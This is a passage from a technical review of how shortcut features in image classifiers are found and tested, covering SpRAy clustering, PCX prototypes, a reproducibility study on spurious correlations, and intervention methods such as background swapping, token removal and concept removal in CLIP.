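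A channel's relevance predicts its effect on the output better than its activation does. In *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026) tested this on two networks for drone images, one that marks flooded areas and one that detects cars. They ranked the channels by different measures, removed or inserted them in that order, and recorded how much the output changed across 100 images. Ranking by activation did only slightly better than a random order. Ranking by relevance, computed with LRP-ε, did better, as did two gradient-based methods.

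Activations can also fail to reveal a shortcut feature that sits beside a genuine object. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) added a small grey square to a quarter of the aeroplane images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on the result and searched its activations for outliers, but the search was barely better than chance at finding the marked aeroplanes. The same search worked perfectly when they put the square on images from all classes and relabelled them as aeroplanes, probably because a marked frog differs much more from ordinary aeroplanes than a marked aeroplane does. They did not try relevance scores on these images, so the experiment does not show whether relevance would have done better.

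Dreyer and colleagues made a more direct comparison, though only a visual one. They used UMAP to plot images of eight cat species, first by their activations and then by their relevance scores. The species separated more clearly by relevance. Some of this difference may be automatic, because relevance measures contribution to a particular class's score. If they calculated it for each image's own species, the relevance scores already contained information about the label before any clustering.

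### Spectral relevance analysis

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced, clusters the heatmaps of many images from one class so that a person has to inspect only a few kinds of heatmap. Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, and a shortcut may appear in only a fraction of them.

The procedure begins by calculating a heatmap for each image and shrinking all the heatmaps to the same small size. It then builds a graph with one point per heatmap and links between similar ones. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a common way to do this. Each heatmap $h_i$ has links only to its nearest neighbours, with strength

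$$s_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ controls how quickly the strength falls with distance. All other pairs get a strength of 0.

If $S$ is the matrix of link strengths and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the total strength of each heatmap's links, the graph Laplacian is

$$L=I-D^{-1}S.$$

An eigenvector of $L$ is a list of numbers, one per heatmap, that multiplication by $L$ only scales by a constant, called the eigenvalue. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues give similar numbers to strongly linked heatmaps. SpRAy takes the $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, which give each heatmap $k$ numbers. An ordinary algorithm such as k-means then clusters the heatmaps by these numbers.

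In a simple example with four heatmaps, two highlight a horse and two highlight a tag in the corner. The link strength is 1 within each pair and 0.1 between heatmaps from different pairs, and the calculation leaves out each heatmap's similarity to itself. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.33, 1.83 and 1.83. The first eigenvector, (1, 1, 1, 1), doesn't separate the heatmaps because it gives them all the same value. The second, (1, 1, −1, −1), separates the horse heatmaps from the tag heatmaps.

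The jump from 0.33 to 1.83, called an eigengap, comes after the second eigenvalue and so suggests two clusters. If no links joined the two pairs, the second eigenvalue would also be 0. Unlike k-means on the heatmaps, this method can find clusters that are not round. Delzer and Bender suggest this as a possible reason for choosing it.

### The horse tag and the aeroplane border

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to horse pictures from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. The classifier was an older type based on Fisher vectors, which summarise the local features of an image statistically. SpRAy found four kinds of heatmap:

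- the horse and its rider
- a source tag in upright pictures
- hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
- a source tag in wide pictures

About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, which named the source of the photograph. Researchers had already found this shortcut by inspecting heatmaps before SpRAy recovered it. Cutting out the tag weakened the prediction of "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". For comparison, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested a neural network that focused on the horse and rider, and its prediction barely changed when they removed the tag. They call such a shortcut a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's reactions.

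Two of the four clusters represent the same shortcut, the tag. They probably separated because giving all the heatmaps the same shape puts the tag in different places for upright and wide pictures. The number of clusters therefore need not match the number of features the classifier uses. The hurdles are a second possible shortcut, since a picture can show a horse without a hurdle.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network that manual inspection had missed. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the borders of non-square ones. In aeroplane pictures, the padding was mostly plain blue. Large eigengaps for the class "aeroplane" suggested that its heatmaps fell into distinct groups, and one group highlighted the padding. Changing how they padded the images strongly affected the network's output.

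### Ranking a thousand classes

Inspecting the eigenvalues of each class by hand is practical for the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, but not for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Anders and colleagues therefore rank the classes by how well their clusters separate. They compare the spread within clusters, $S^{(w)}$, with the spread between the cluster centres, $S^{(b)}$:

$$S^{(w)}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{x\in c_k}(x-\mu_k)(x-\mu_k)^\top,\qquad S^{(b)}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^\top.$$

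Here $x$ is the list of eigenvector values for one heatmap, $\mu_k$ is the average of cluster $c_k$, and $\mu$ is the average over the class. Fisher discriminant analysis finds the directions in which $S^{(b)}$ is largest relative to $S^{(w)}$.

In one dimension, the comparison is the ratio of between-cluster spread to within-cluster spread. The clusters {0, 2} and {10, 12} have a within-cluster spread of 4 and a between-cluster spread of 50, so the ratio is 12.5. For {0, 2} and {3, 5}, it is 1.1. Since $S^{(b)}$ counts each cluster once, whatever its size, a small cluster of unusual heatmaps can raise the score considerably. The final score for a class, $\tau$, is the average over several clusterings, for example with different numbers of clusters.

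Anders and colleagues first tested the score on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They made ten versions, each with 20% of the images of a single digit coloured and everything else left white. They trained a network on each version, then tested it on images all in that colour. A network that had learned the colour as a shortcut would mistake many of them for the digit that was sometimes coloured in training.

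For the digits 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9, the networks had learned the shortcut, and the score was high. Accuracy on the coloured images was below 30%, compared with 98 to 99% on normal ones. For 2 and 4, the networks had hardly learned the shortcut. The score was misleading for 8 and 1. The networks mistook many coloured images for 8, but the score for 8 was close to 0. For 1, the score was high although the networks made comparatively few such mistakes, possibly because the heatmaps kept the colour channels separate. Coloured and white digits might therefore have had different heatmaps even where colour hardly affected the prediction.

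On ImageNet, the researchers looked for suspected shortcuts in the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, the score was good at ranking classes with a suspected shortcut above those without. In the other two sets, it was close to chance. They conclude that a high score is an excellent sign of a shortcut, while a low score does not rule one out. However, the random set is the fairest test of the whole ranking because it covers the full range of scores. Suspected shortcuts were rare in that set, so the result is uncertain, but it is still not evidence that the score works. The researchers also decided for themselves what counted as a shortcut.

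The clusters did reveal some plausible candidates:

- a watermark in pictures of garbage trucks
- two watermarks in pictures of cartons, one of which also appears in other classes
- the heads of mannequins wearing stoles
- a grey border and a watermark in pictures of mountain bikes

The class "laptop" stood out because it had many nearly identical pictures of a laptop lid, rendered from the same angle on a white background. The most distinct cluster is not always the suspicious one. For "swimming trunks", the two clusters that contributed most to the score contained ordinary pictures of trunks, and only the third seemed to show a shortcut, based on men's bare chests.

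The clusters in this class also separated best at an intermediate layer, whereas those in "laptop" and "mountain bike" separated best at the input pixels. Searching at only one depth could miss some of these clusters.

### Prototypes of a prediction

SpRAy originally compared images' heatmaps position by position. Dreyer and colleagues developed prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), which instead clusters lists of relevance scores, with one score per channel. A tag then counts as the same concept wherever it appears, as long as the same channels respond to it.

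For each class $k$, PCX models the relevance scores $\nu$ as a Gaussian mixture:

$$p^k(\nu)=\sum_i\lambda_i^k\,\mathcal{N}(\nu;\mu_i^k,\Sigma_i^k),\qquad \sum_i\lambda_i^k=1.$$

Each Gaussian describes one group of similar predictions. Its weight $\lambda_i^k$ is the group's share of the class, its mean $\mu_i^k$ is the prototype, and its covariance $\Sigma_i^k$ describes how much the relevance scores vary within the group and which ones rise and fall together. The researcher chooses the number of Gaussians. The mean rarely matches a real image exactly, so PCX shows the training image closest to it.

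For a new prediction, PCX finds the prototype whose Gaussian gives its relevance scores the highest probability density. The difference $\nu-\mu_i^k$ shows which concepts contributed more or less than usual. In one flamingo picture, for example, red plumage contributed less than in the prototype and water contributed more. The water may be compensating for missing features of the bird, which would suggest a shortcut. If even the best prototype gives a low density, the prediction is an outlier.

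The covariance can be hard to estimate. The VGG-16 layer that the researchers used to compare classes has 512 channels, so a full covariance matrix has more than 131,000 separate entries. An ImageNet class has only about 1,300 training images, and these are divided among the Gaussians.

Prototypes revealed several suspected shortcuts in ImageNet, including cats in cartons or buckets, dogs with tennis balls, and white wolves and lynxes behind fences. Other prototypes revealed mislabelled images, such as tigers in the class "tiger cat" and buses in "passenger car", which refers to a railway carriage. A distinct group of predictions may therefore reflect mislabelled images rather than a second way of recognising the same class.

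PCX can also show similarities between classes. Dreyer and colleagues calculated one prototype for each of the first 20 ImageNet classes and compared them by cosine similarity. The fish classes formed one cluster and the birds another. The prototypes for two small birds, the brambling and the robin, had a similarity of 80%. The model used an orange-brown colour to predict both, while a grey-and-white spotted texture distinguished the brambling. This is better evidence of higher-level structure than similar activations would be, because the shared concepts contributed to the predictions. But the fish prototypes might be similar because the model used the water, so the researcher still has to identify the shared concepts.

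### Cars and floods

Heydari and colleagues extended PCX from classifying images to detecting cars and marking flooded areas. For the car detector, which had 435 training images, they fitted four Gaussians to the relevance scores of its detections. The prototypes showed white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars. The blurry group made up 11% of the training examples and had a cosine similarity of −0.98 with the average for all cars.

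The first three groups need not involve a shortcut. Cars come in different colours, and a detector can reasonably use white doors to recognise a white car. Colour may have dominated because the relevance scores came from the first block of the network, where channels usually detect simple features. The researchers set the number of groups, so finding four does not show that the detector has exactly four strategies.

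PCX also helped explain why a detector mistook a roof window for a white car. The concept for the side windows of white vehicles contributed much more to this prediction than it does in the nearest prototype, and PCX marked the prediction as an outlier. This is one selected example, so it does not show how often such outlier flags would be right.

For floods, the researchers used 1,321 training images and ten Gaussians. Some prototypes showed long, narrow floods, one a flooded plain, and another a flooded street. The concepts mainly represented the colour of the water and floods near vegetation, roads or buildings. Water is part of what defines a flood, but a network that relied on nearby roads might miss floods in open country. The study did not test whether this network did so.

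### A harder test of SpRAy

The horse tag appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures, and Anders and colleagues coloured the same share of the images of each digit. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on five datasets in which far fewer images broke the correlation between the class and a spurious attribute. Each dataset had two classes, and the attribute had two values.

| Dataset | Classes | Spurious attribute |
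|---|---|---|
| Squares | dark or bright small square | brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | not smiling or smiling | opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | not blond or blond | gender |
| Camelyon17 | healthy tissue or breast cancer metastases | colour cast, which depends on the hospital |
| Follicles | early or growing ovarian follicles | size of the follicle |

They made a symmetric and an asymmetric variant of each of the first four datasets and used Follicles unchanged, giving nine variants. In the symmetric variants, 98% of the images in each class had the usual value of the spurious attribute and 2% had the other value. In the asymmetric variants, one class was split evenly between the two values and the other was split 98 to 2. Each of these eight variants had 800 training images and 200 validation images, so every rare group had eight training images and two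 validation images. Follicles had 1,507 images in total, with 93 training images in its smallest group.

The classifiers, all ResNet-18s, relied heavily on the shortcuts. On the symmetric Squares data, their accuracy averaged 51.1% across the four groups and was 1.8% in the worst group.

Delzer and Bender then used SpRAy to label the spurious attribute within each class. They calculated relevance with CRP at various layers, tried different numbers of eigenvectors and applied four clustering algorithms. The automatic clusters were almost never usable, perhaps because the groups differed so much in size. Drawing boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots worked better. The next table gives the results for the rare groups, with the number of correct labels calculated from the percentages in the paper.

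| Variant | True size of rare groups | Images SpRAy assigned to them | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 10 and 10 | 10 and 11 | 10 and 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 10 and 10 | 30 and 12 | 6 and 7 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 10 | no usable labels | – |
| Blond, symmetric | 10 and 10 | no usable labels | – |
| Blond, asymmetric | 10 | no usable labels | – |
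| Camelyon17, symmetric | 10 and 10 | none usable for one class, 11 for the other | 8 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Follicles | 125 and 114 | 92 and 145 | 70 and 92 |

SpRAy worked well on Squares, where the spurious attribute is the brightness of the background. It failed on both Blond variants, where gender involves many features of a face. The labels for four of the nine variants were not good enough to use in later experiments. The tables and detailed discussion show that asymmetric Smiling was one of these four, although one passage in the paper names the symmetric variant instead. The Follicles row also needs caution because the table it comes from lists 660 large growing follicles, while the description of the dataset gives 459.

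The rarity of the exceptions does not explain all the failures. In the asymmetric Camelyon17 data, SpRAy found nine of the ten exceptions in the cancer class. But in the healthy class, where the two colour casts were equally common, only about 67% of SpRAy's labels were correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some of the failed attempts may have found other shortcuts. In Camelyon17, SpRAy sometimes grouped images that were partly covered by a black bar. The bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue, so it predicted the class. In Blond, the images often clustered by background colour instead of by gender. Delzer and Bender had no labels for these features and did not investigate whether the classifiers relied on them. SpRAy picks out the most distinct relevance patterns, which may not involve the attribute the researcher has in mind.

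The successful results took a lot of tuning. For Squares, an intermediate layer gave clearer clusters than the layer just before the output, while the other datasets usually needed one of the last layers. Clear heatmaps did not reliably lead to good clusters, and UMAP plots often split a large group into several pieces. Delzer and Bender knew which attribute they were looking for and could recognise a good plot. They doubt that someone without this knowledge would have got the same results.

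### What the labels were worth

The labels matter because many methods for correcting a classifier need to know which images have which value of the spurious attribute. Delzer and Bender compared five methods:

- P-ClArC removes the concept direction for the spurious attribute from the activations.
- RR-ClArC retrains the classifier with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction.
- DFR retrains only the last layer, on equally sized groups.
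- Group DRO gives more weight to groups with high error.
- CFKD adds edited images that change the classifier's prediction but not the true class.

The table gives the accuracy averaged equally over the four groups. In cells with two figures, the first uses true labels and the second uses SpRAy labels. CFKD does not use labels for the spurious attribute.

| Variant | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
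|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 78.6 / 76.1% | 79.6 / 86.8% | 52.1 / 52.1% | 61.3 / 64.2% | 94.5% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 85.2 / 76.2% | 92.4 / 90.4% | 73.9 / 68.8% | 77.1 / 76.8% | 91.5% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 65.9 / 64.6% | 68.7 / 57.0% | 57.5 / 54.0% | 56.3 / 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 65.6% | 80.5% | 58.2% | 64.0% | 86.6% |
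| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 79.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 77.1% | 78.6% | 76.9% | 77.2% | 87.2% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 78.7% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.5 / 76.5% | 75.1 / 75.8% | 81.8 / 77.5% | 81.0 / 77.0% | 75.4% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 76.6 / 78.3% | 79.8 / 68.8% | 82.7 / 76.1% | 79.2 / 73.5% | 83.9% |

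Accuracy was lower with SpRAy labels than with true labels in 14 of the 20 comparisons, and the average loss was 2.8 points. The worst outcome was for RR-ClArC on Follicles, where accuracy was 72.5% without correction, 79.8% after correction with true labels, and 68.8% after correction with SpRAy labels.

Label errors cannot explain all of these differences. The labels for Squares were nearly perfect, yet using them raised RR-ClArC's result by 7.2 points on the symmetric variant and lowered P-ClArC's by 9.0 points on the asymmetric one. A more likely cause is how the researchers chose the final model. They tried many settings and kept the one with the best average group accuracy on the validation images. With two images in a rare group, the measured accuracy for that group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so luck strongly influenced the choice.

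Wrong labels made selecting a model on the validation images even less reliable. On symmetric Smiling, RR-ClArC with SpRAy labels produced one model about as good as the best one with true labels, but the researchers selected a worse one because the validation images were mislabelled. On Follicles, validation accuracy had no meaningful relation to test accuracy with SpRAy labels.

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine variants when the other methods used true labels, and it needs no labels for the spurious attribute. But it needs someone to judge whether an edited image still belongs to its original class. In this study, the researchers used a second network for this, which they had trained on data without the correlation. This gave CFKD help that a team with only biased images would have to get from a human expert.

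### Shortcuts that leave no split

SpRAy could separate the horse pictures with a tag from those without because both kinds were common. If every horse picture had the tag, there would be no such split. Suppose the relevance of the tag, the horse's head and its legs is (6, 3, 0) in one picture and (6, 0, 3) in another. The distance between the two lists is 4.24 with or without the tag, because the tag's relevance is the same in both pictures, even though it supplies two thirds of the score. The clusters would then depend on which part of the horse was visible.

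A class with a universal shortcut can therefore have a low separability score and look harmless. The average relevance reveals the shortcut, since it is 6 for the tag and 1.5 for each part of the horse. Researchers should look at the average heatmap of the whole class before they look for clusters within it. PCX makes this easier because each prototype includes the average relevance of every concept, including concepts that all the prototypes of the class share.

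A shortcut feature that varies gradually may also leave no clear split between clusters. In the Smiling data, every picture had the watermark, and only its opacity varied. Delzer and Bender suggest this as one reason SpRAy did much worse than they had expected from its success with the horse tag.

Pooling the classes does not necessarily help. If every horse picture has a tag and no car picture does, horses and cars will probably form separate clusters, but they might well do so without the tag too. Because the clusters match the classes, the classifier appears to work. Pooling becomes useful when some car pictures also have the tag, because they may join the horse pictures in a mixed cluster.

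Pooling can also reveal a shortcut shared by whole classes. If nearly all the wolves and lynxes are behind fences and few other animals are, the two classes may form a mixed cluster because the classifier uses the fence. Since wolves and lynxes are both carnivores, a researcher could mistake this cluster for higher-level structure unless they checked which concepts had the highest relevance.

When pooling classes, the researcher also has to decide which score to explain. Suppose water adds 4 to the "waterbird" score and takes 4 from the "landbird" score. If the researcher calculates relevance for each image's own class, water gets +4 for a waterbird on a lake and −4 for a landbird on the same lake, so the two images lie far apart even though water influences both predictions. Calculating relevance for "waterbird" in every image gives water +4 in both and makes a mixed cluster more likely.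 The heatmaps from the Smiling data show the same reversal, with a bold watermark counting towards "smiling" and against "not smiling".

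## Checking by intervention whether the model relies on the feature

A relevance score divides up a prediction the model has already made, so it does not show what the model would have predicted if the bird had been against a different background. To find out, the researcher has to change the background, or the model's representation of it, and run the model again.

### Why a model can encode a feature without using it

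Clusters form around the features that differ most between images, but a prediction depends only on the differences that affect which class scores highest. Suppose the last layer of a bird classifier scores each class with its own weighted sum of the concept scores, and two images differ in two concepts.

| Concept | Difference in score | Weight for "waterbird" | Weight for "landbird" | Effect on the lead of "waterbird" |
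|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bill shape | 0.5 | 4 | −2 | 3 |

Water contributes 16 to the squared distance between the images and bill shape contributes 0.25, so k-means would group such images by water. But water raises both class scores equally, so it cannot change the prediction. Bill shape can decide the prediction, although it hardly affects the clusters. Later layers may also discard a feature.

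*Representation Is Not Reliance* (Gröbner, Arnold and Clement, 2026) distinguishes what a model encodes from what it relies on by comparing two models. The researchers trained one model on images with a shortcut and used automated concept discovery to find the visual patterns that might carry it. They then looked for the same patterns, defined by the same examples, in a model trained without the bias.

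In the first model, the shortcut concepts predicted the class while the bias was present but no longer did when the distribution of images shifted. In the second model, the patterns were still separable and picked out coherent regions of the image. Clustering the second model's concept scores could therefore produce much the same mixed cluster, although its training gave it no reason to use the shortcut.

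The second model's concepts also predicted the class again once the researchers restored the shortcut to the images. How well a concept predicts the label therefore depends partly on the test images and is poor evidence of what the model uses. The intervention gave more direct evidence, because weakening the image regions that carried the shortcut changed how much the predictions relied on it.

Reliance comes in degrees. *Inference Dynamics* measures it as the drop in the score $z_c$ of the predicted class $c$ when the researcher removes a cue $q$ from image $x$:

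$$\Delta_q(x)=z_c(x)-z_c(x^{\setminus q}).$$

Editing a cue can lower a class's score considerably without changing the predicted class. The score can also fall because the edit lowers the scores of all classes, as with water in the table above. It is safer to also record the class's lead over the next-highest class and how often the prediction changes.

### Swapping the background

The most direct intervention is to cut the object out, place it on a new background at the same size and position, and compare the predictions. This comparison needs a control for the effects of editing, such as the Mixed-same images of ImageNet-9.

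Suppose a researcher edits 200 pictures of gulls on lakes. Replacing the lake with a different lake changes the model's prediction for 8 pictures, and replacing it with a forest changes the prediction for 60. The 8 changes reflect traces of editing and differences between lakes, so the change from lake to forest accounts for roughly 52 more, or 26% of the pictures.

One replacement background per image is not enough. *Inference Dynamics* measures how far a prediction remains from the prediction for a matched image without the cue, as a share of the original distance. On Waterbirds, removing the background from the input left 36% of the distance. This figure would have been zero if the edit had been identical to the one in the matched images, so two ways of removing the same background evidently led to noticeably different predictions.

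Image generators can produce many backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2026) introduces COVAR, a benchmark that systematically varies objects and backgrounds, and uses it to test 18 versions of CLIP. Its supplement reports that an image editor placed objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 backgrounds, which gave 33,000 images. In a separate check, 41 participants rated how well the edits preserved the object at 4.86 out of 5. That rules out most damage to the object, but an image with a perfectly preserved object can still look unnatural if the background doesn't suit it, such as a zebra in a living room.

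The supplement also lists the classes CLIP predicted most often for some of the backgrounds. For railway tracks, these were "locomotive", "bullet train" and "freight car". The tracks probably prompted the last two, since neither is among the 33 classes. For the desert, CLIP predicted "Arabian camel", which is weaker evidence because some of the pictures showed a camel. Comparing the same objects on different backgrounds would show whether the background or the object led to the prediction.

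Agarwal and colleagues also warn against attributing every loss of accuracy to reliance on the background. They criticise CounterAnimals, an earlier benchmark, for doing this, because many errors come from an unusual viewpoint, a smaller object or confusion between similar classes. When they extended the scene around an object so that the object filled less of the image, accuracy fell by at least about 25% in every class.

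Size and background can also interact. CLIP recognised an African elephant on a railway track, but labelled it a freight car in a version where the elephant was smaller. The tracks were in both images, so they may have mattered only when the elephant was harder to recognise.

### Cues that outlast their removal

Removing a cue from the input tests whether the model relies on it at all. Removing it from a later layer can give a different result, because by then the information may have spread to other parts of the representation.

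*Inference Dynamics* traces this process by running a classifier on an image and on a matched image without the cue. At layer $l$, it takes the activations $h_l^+$ from the first run but replaces those at the cue's location with the activations $h_l^-$ from the second:

$$\tilde h_l=(1-M_l)\odot h_l^+ + M_l\odot h_l^-.$$

The mask $M_l$ is 1 at the cue's location and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies position by position. The network then finishes its calculation from $\tilde h_l$ and gives the class a new score, $z_{l,c}$. The measure of success, called withdrawability, is

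$$W_l=\frac{z_c(x)-z_{l,c}}{z_c(x)-z_c(x^{\setminus q})}.$$

Suppose the "waterbird" score is 7 with the lake and 3 without it. A replacement that lowers the score to 4 has a withdrawability of 0.75, while one that lowers it only to 6.8 has 0.05. In the second case, the model still relies on the lake, but changing the activations where the lake appeared no longer undoes its effect.

The paper tested a ResNet-50 and a transformer on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. In 86% to 93% of image pairs, withdrawability fell below a threshold and stayed there for several layers. This "lock-in" typically began between 57% and 66% of the way through the network. In most pairs, the difference between the two runs had started to spread beyond the cue's location before lock-in. These percentages cover only cues whose removal clearly lowered the score, so they do not measure how often classifiers rely on backgrounds.

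Some lock-in is inevitable in a transformer that classifies from its class token, because the intervention replaces only patch tokens, and replacing them after the last layer cannot affect the prediction. But lock-in need not happen as early as it did on Waterbirds, where the median for the transformer was 57% of the depth. If an intervention on the water patches in a late layer has no effect, the researcher should repeat it in an earlier layer or at the input before concluding that the model ignores water.

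Removing the background from the input raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 75.8% to 85.7% but lowered accuracy on images whose background suits the bird from 98.1% to 93.0%, averaged over the two networks. This drop would be expected if the background had been helping, but it may also reflect damage from the edits. Accuracy alone cannot separate the two explanations.

### Masking groups of patches

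Agarwal and colleagues also test reliance without supplying a new background. Their method, Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), uses CLIP's patch activations to group an image's patches into seven clusters, such as the car, the water and the sky. It then masks one cluster at a time and measures the change in the prediction. Results were similar with three to ten clusters.

The method decides whether the object or the background drove a prediction by comparing the important regions with an outline of the foreground drawn by Grounded SAM, a segmentation model. On ImageNet pictures that people had also outlined, the area shared by the human and Grounded SAM outlines averaged 93% of their combined area. In photographs of cars in water, CCI highlighted the car when CLIP was right, and the water and sky when CLIP predicted "ship". These examples are persuasive, but Agarwal and colleagues selected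 them.

Their comparison on Waterbirds is harder to interpret. For misclassified birds, CCI gave the background an average importance of 0.16, while TextSpan, an earlier method, gave it 0.04. The researchers take the higher figure as a sign that CCI is better at diagnosing reliance on backgrounds. But the background's true importance is unknown, and CLIP may misclassify some birds because of the birds themselves.

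CCI is fast because it masks patches only at the transformer's final block. If lock-in also occurs in CLIP, the class token and the bird's patches may already contain information about the water by that block, so CCI would underestimate reliance on the background. Masking the same clusters at the input would test this. As a control, the researcher can mask the same number of randomly chosen patches, since hiding much of an image may change the prediction regardless of what the hidden patches show.

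### Removing tokens

If masking replaces patches with black or grey squares, the model may respond to the squares themselves, an effect known as missingness bias. A transformer accepts any number of patches, so the researcher can avoid this bias by leaving patches out instead.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, did this with three ImageNet transformers of the same design. The representation of one patch is called a token, and each image had 196 of them. The researchers removed one token at a time and recorded how far the model's confidence in the correct class fell. With $\hat y$ for the original confidence and $\hat y_{-k}$ for the confidence without token $k$, the token's influence is

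$$\Delta_k=\hat y-\hat y_{-k}.$$

They then compared the tokens inside the box that people had drawn around the object with those outside it:

$$\text{A-TSI}=\frac{\text{mean influence outside the box}}{\text{mean influence inside the box}},\qquad \text{M-TSI}=\frac{\text{largest influence outside the box}}{\text{largest influence inside the box}}.$$

An M-TSI above 1 means the most influential token lies outside the box. The analysis excluded 11,221 images whose boxes covered almost the whole image. Of the rest, all three models classified 26,317 correctly, and at least one model misclassified the other 12,458.

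| Training | A-TSI, all models correct | M-TSI, all models correct | M-TSI, at least one model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| DINO | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| MAE | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

DINO and MAE (masked autoencoding, in which the model learns to fill in hidden parts of an image) both train models without labels. On correctly classified images, the DINO model relied much less on tokens outside the box than the MAE model, which relied on them about as much as the model trained with labels. Training without labels therefore does not in itself reduce reliance on surroundings. The differences are too large to be chance variation between images, but the study had only one model of each kind, so another model trained the same way might give different figures.

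M-TSI also depends on the size of the object. For DINO, it averaged 0.64 when the box covered up to 40 tokens and 0.24 when it covered 121 to 160. Kang and colleagues conclude that M-TSI is better than A-TSI at detecting spurious correlations around small objects. But a smaller box leaves more tokens outside it, so the highest influence is more likely to fall outside by chance. With 20 tokens inside the box and 176 outside, random influences would put the highest one outside in 90% of images. A fair comparison would use randomly placed boxes of the same size.

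A token outside the box is not necessarily spurious either. The classes with the highest M-TSI included "space bar", where the box covers one key but the picture may show a whole keyboard. In "rapeseed", some boxes cover only a few plants, while others cover the entire field. Balls and pucks can be as small as a single token, so the models often had to infer them from the scene. However, some results did reveal shortcuts, such as watermarks that influenced the models more than the object did.

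Measuring influence by removing one token at a time works better for small features, such as watermarks, than for large ones, such as lakes. Suppose a model answers "waterbird" with the same confidence whenever it detects any water. If an image has a hundred water tokens, removing one changes nothing, so each gets an influence of zero, even though removing all of them would change the prediction. To test a feature found by clustering, the researcher should therefore remove all the tokens that show it at once and compare the result with that of removing the same number of other tokens.

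### Removing a concept from the representation

The interventions so far act on regions. Another approach is to remove a concept from the representation itself, which is more closely related to the concept scores that formed the clusters. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, write CLIP's vector for an image as a sum of 50 concept directions $C_j$, each multiplied by a coefficient $\alpha_j$:

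$$a\approx\sum_{j=1}^{50}\alpha_jC_j.$$

They find the directions with a form of PCA and then rotate them so that most of an image's coefficients are either large or close to zero. To remove a concept, they set its coefficient to zero and rebuild the image's vector from the remaining concepts. CLIP classifies the new vector by comparing it with the vectors for "a landbird" and "a waterbird".

Choosing which concepts to remove requires some knowledge of the shortcut. For Waterbirds, the researchers generated descriptions that paired different birds with different backgrounds. They treated a concept as spurious if its best-matching descriptions shared a background but named various birds. For CelebA, they compared descriptions of hair colour with descriptions of eyeglasses, which they used as the spurious attribute instead of gender.

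The sum only approximates the original vector, and the approximation error alone could change the predictions, so the control is a vector rebuilt from all 50 concepts.

| Vector | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.8% | 38.1% | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| Rebuilt from all 50 concepts | 85.5% | 39.0% | 78.1% | 74.9% |
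| Rebuilt without the spurious concepts | 89.6% | 60.7% | 82.6% | 75.1% |

On Waterbirds, removing the concepts accounts for 21.7 points of the 22.6-point gain, so CLIP's predictions depended on them. On CelebA, removal raised worst-group accuracy by only 0.2 points over the control and average accuracy by more, so the gap between the two grew from 3.2 to 7.5 points. The CelebA figures therefore give little reason to think that CLIP relied on eyeglasses, although Zhao and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across datasets.

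A second control would remove the same number of other concepts, as Vitry and colleagues did in the experiment described earlier. Without this control, we can't rule out that some of the gain on Waterbirds comes from simplifying the vector, regardless of which concepts are removed.

Even a large effect is hard to interpret if the concept direction mixes two features. Suppose a picture's activation is (1, 1), where the first number stands for the bird and the second for water. If the direction labelled "water" is really (0.6, 0.8), the picture's coefficient is 1.4, and removing the concept leaves

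$$(1,1)-1.4\times(0.6,0.8)=(0.16,-0.12).$$

The edit has removed 84% of the evidence for the bird and given the water a negative value, so if the prediction changes, the model may have been relying on either the bird or the water. The concepts of Zhao and colleagues are perpendicular to each other, but a direction can be perpendicular to all the others and still combine a bird with its habitat. The researcher can detect such mixing by checking whether removing "water" also makes the model worse at identifying birds photographed away from water.

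Setting a coefficient to zero can also create a vector that no photograph would produce. If forest pictures usually have a water coefficient of −0.5, a coefficient of zero means "slightly watery" rather than "no water". Using the average coefficient over many images avoids extreme values, but the average may fall between the values for lakes and forests, where few real images lie. Using the coefficient from a matched picture of the same bird in a forest is better, but it requires the image edit that the researcher may have been trying to avoid.

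### Planting a known shortcut

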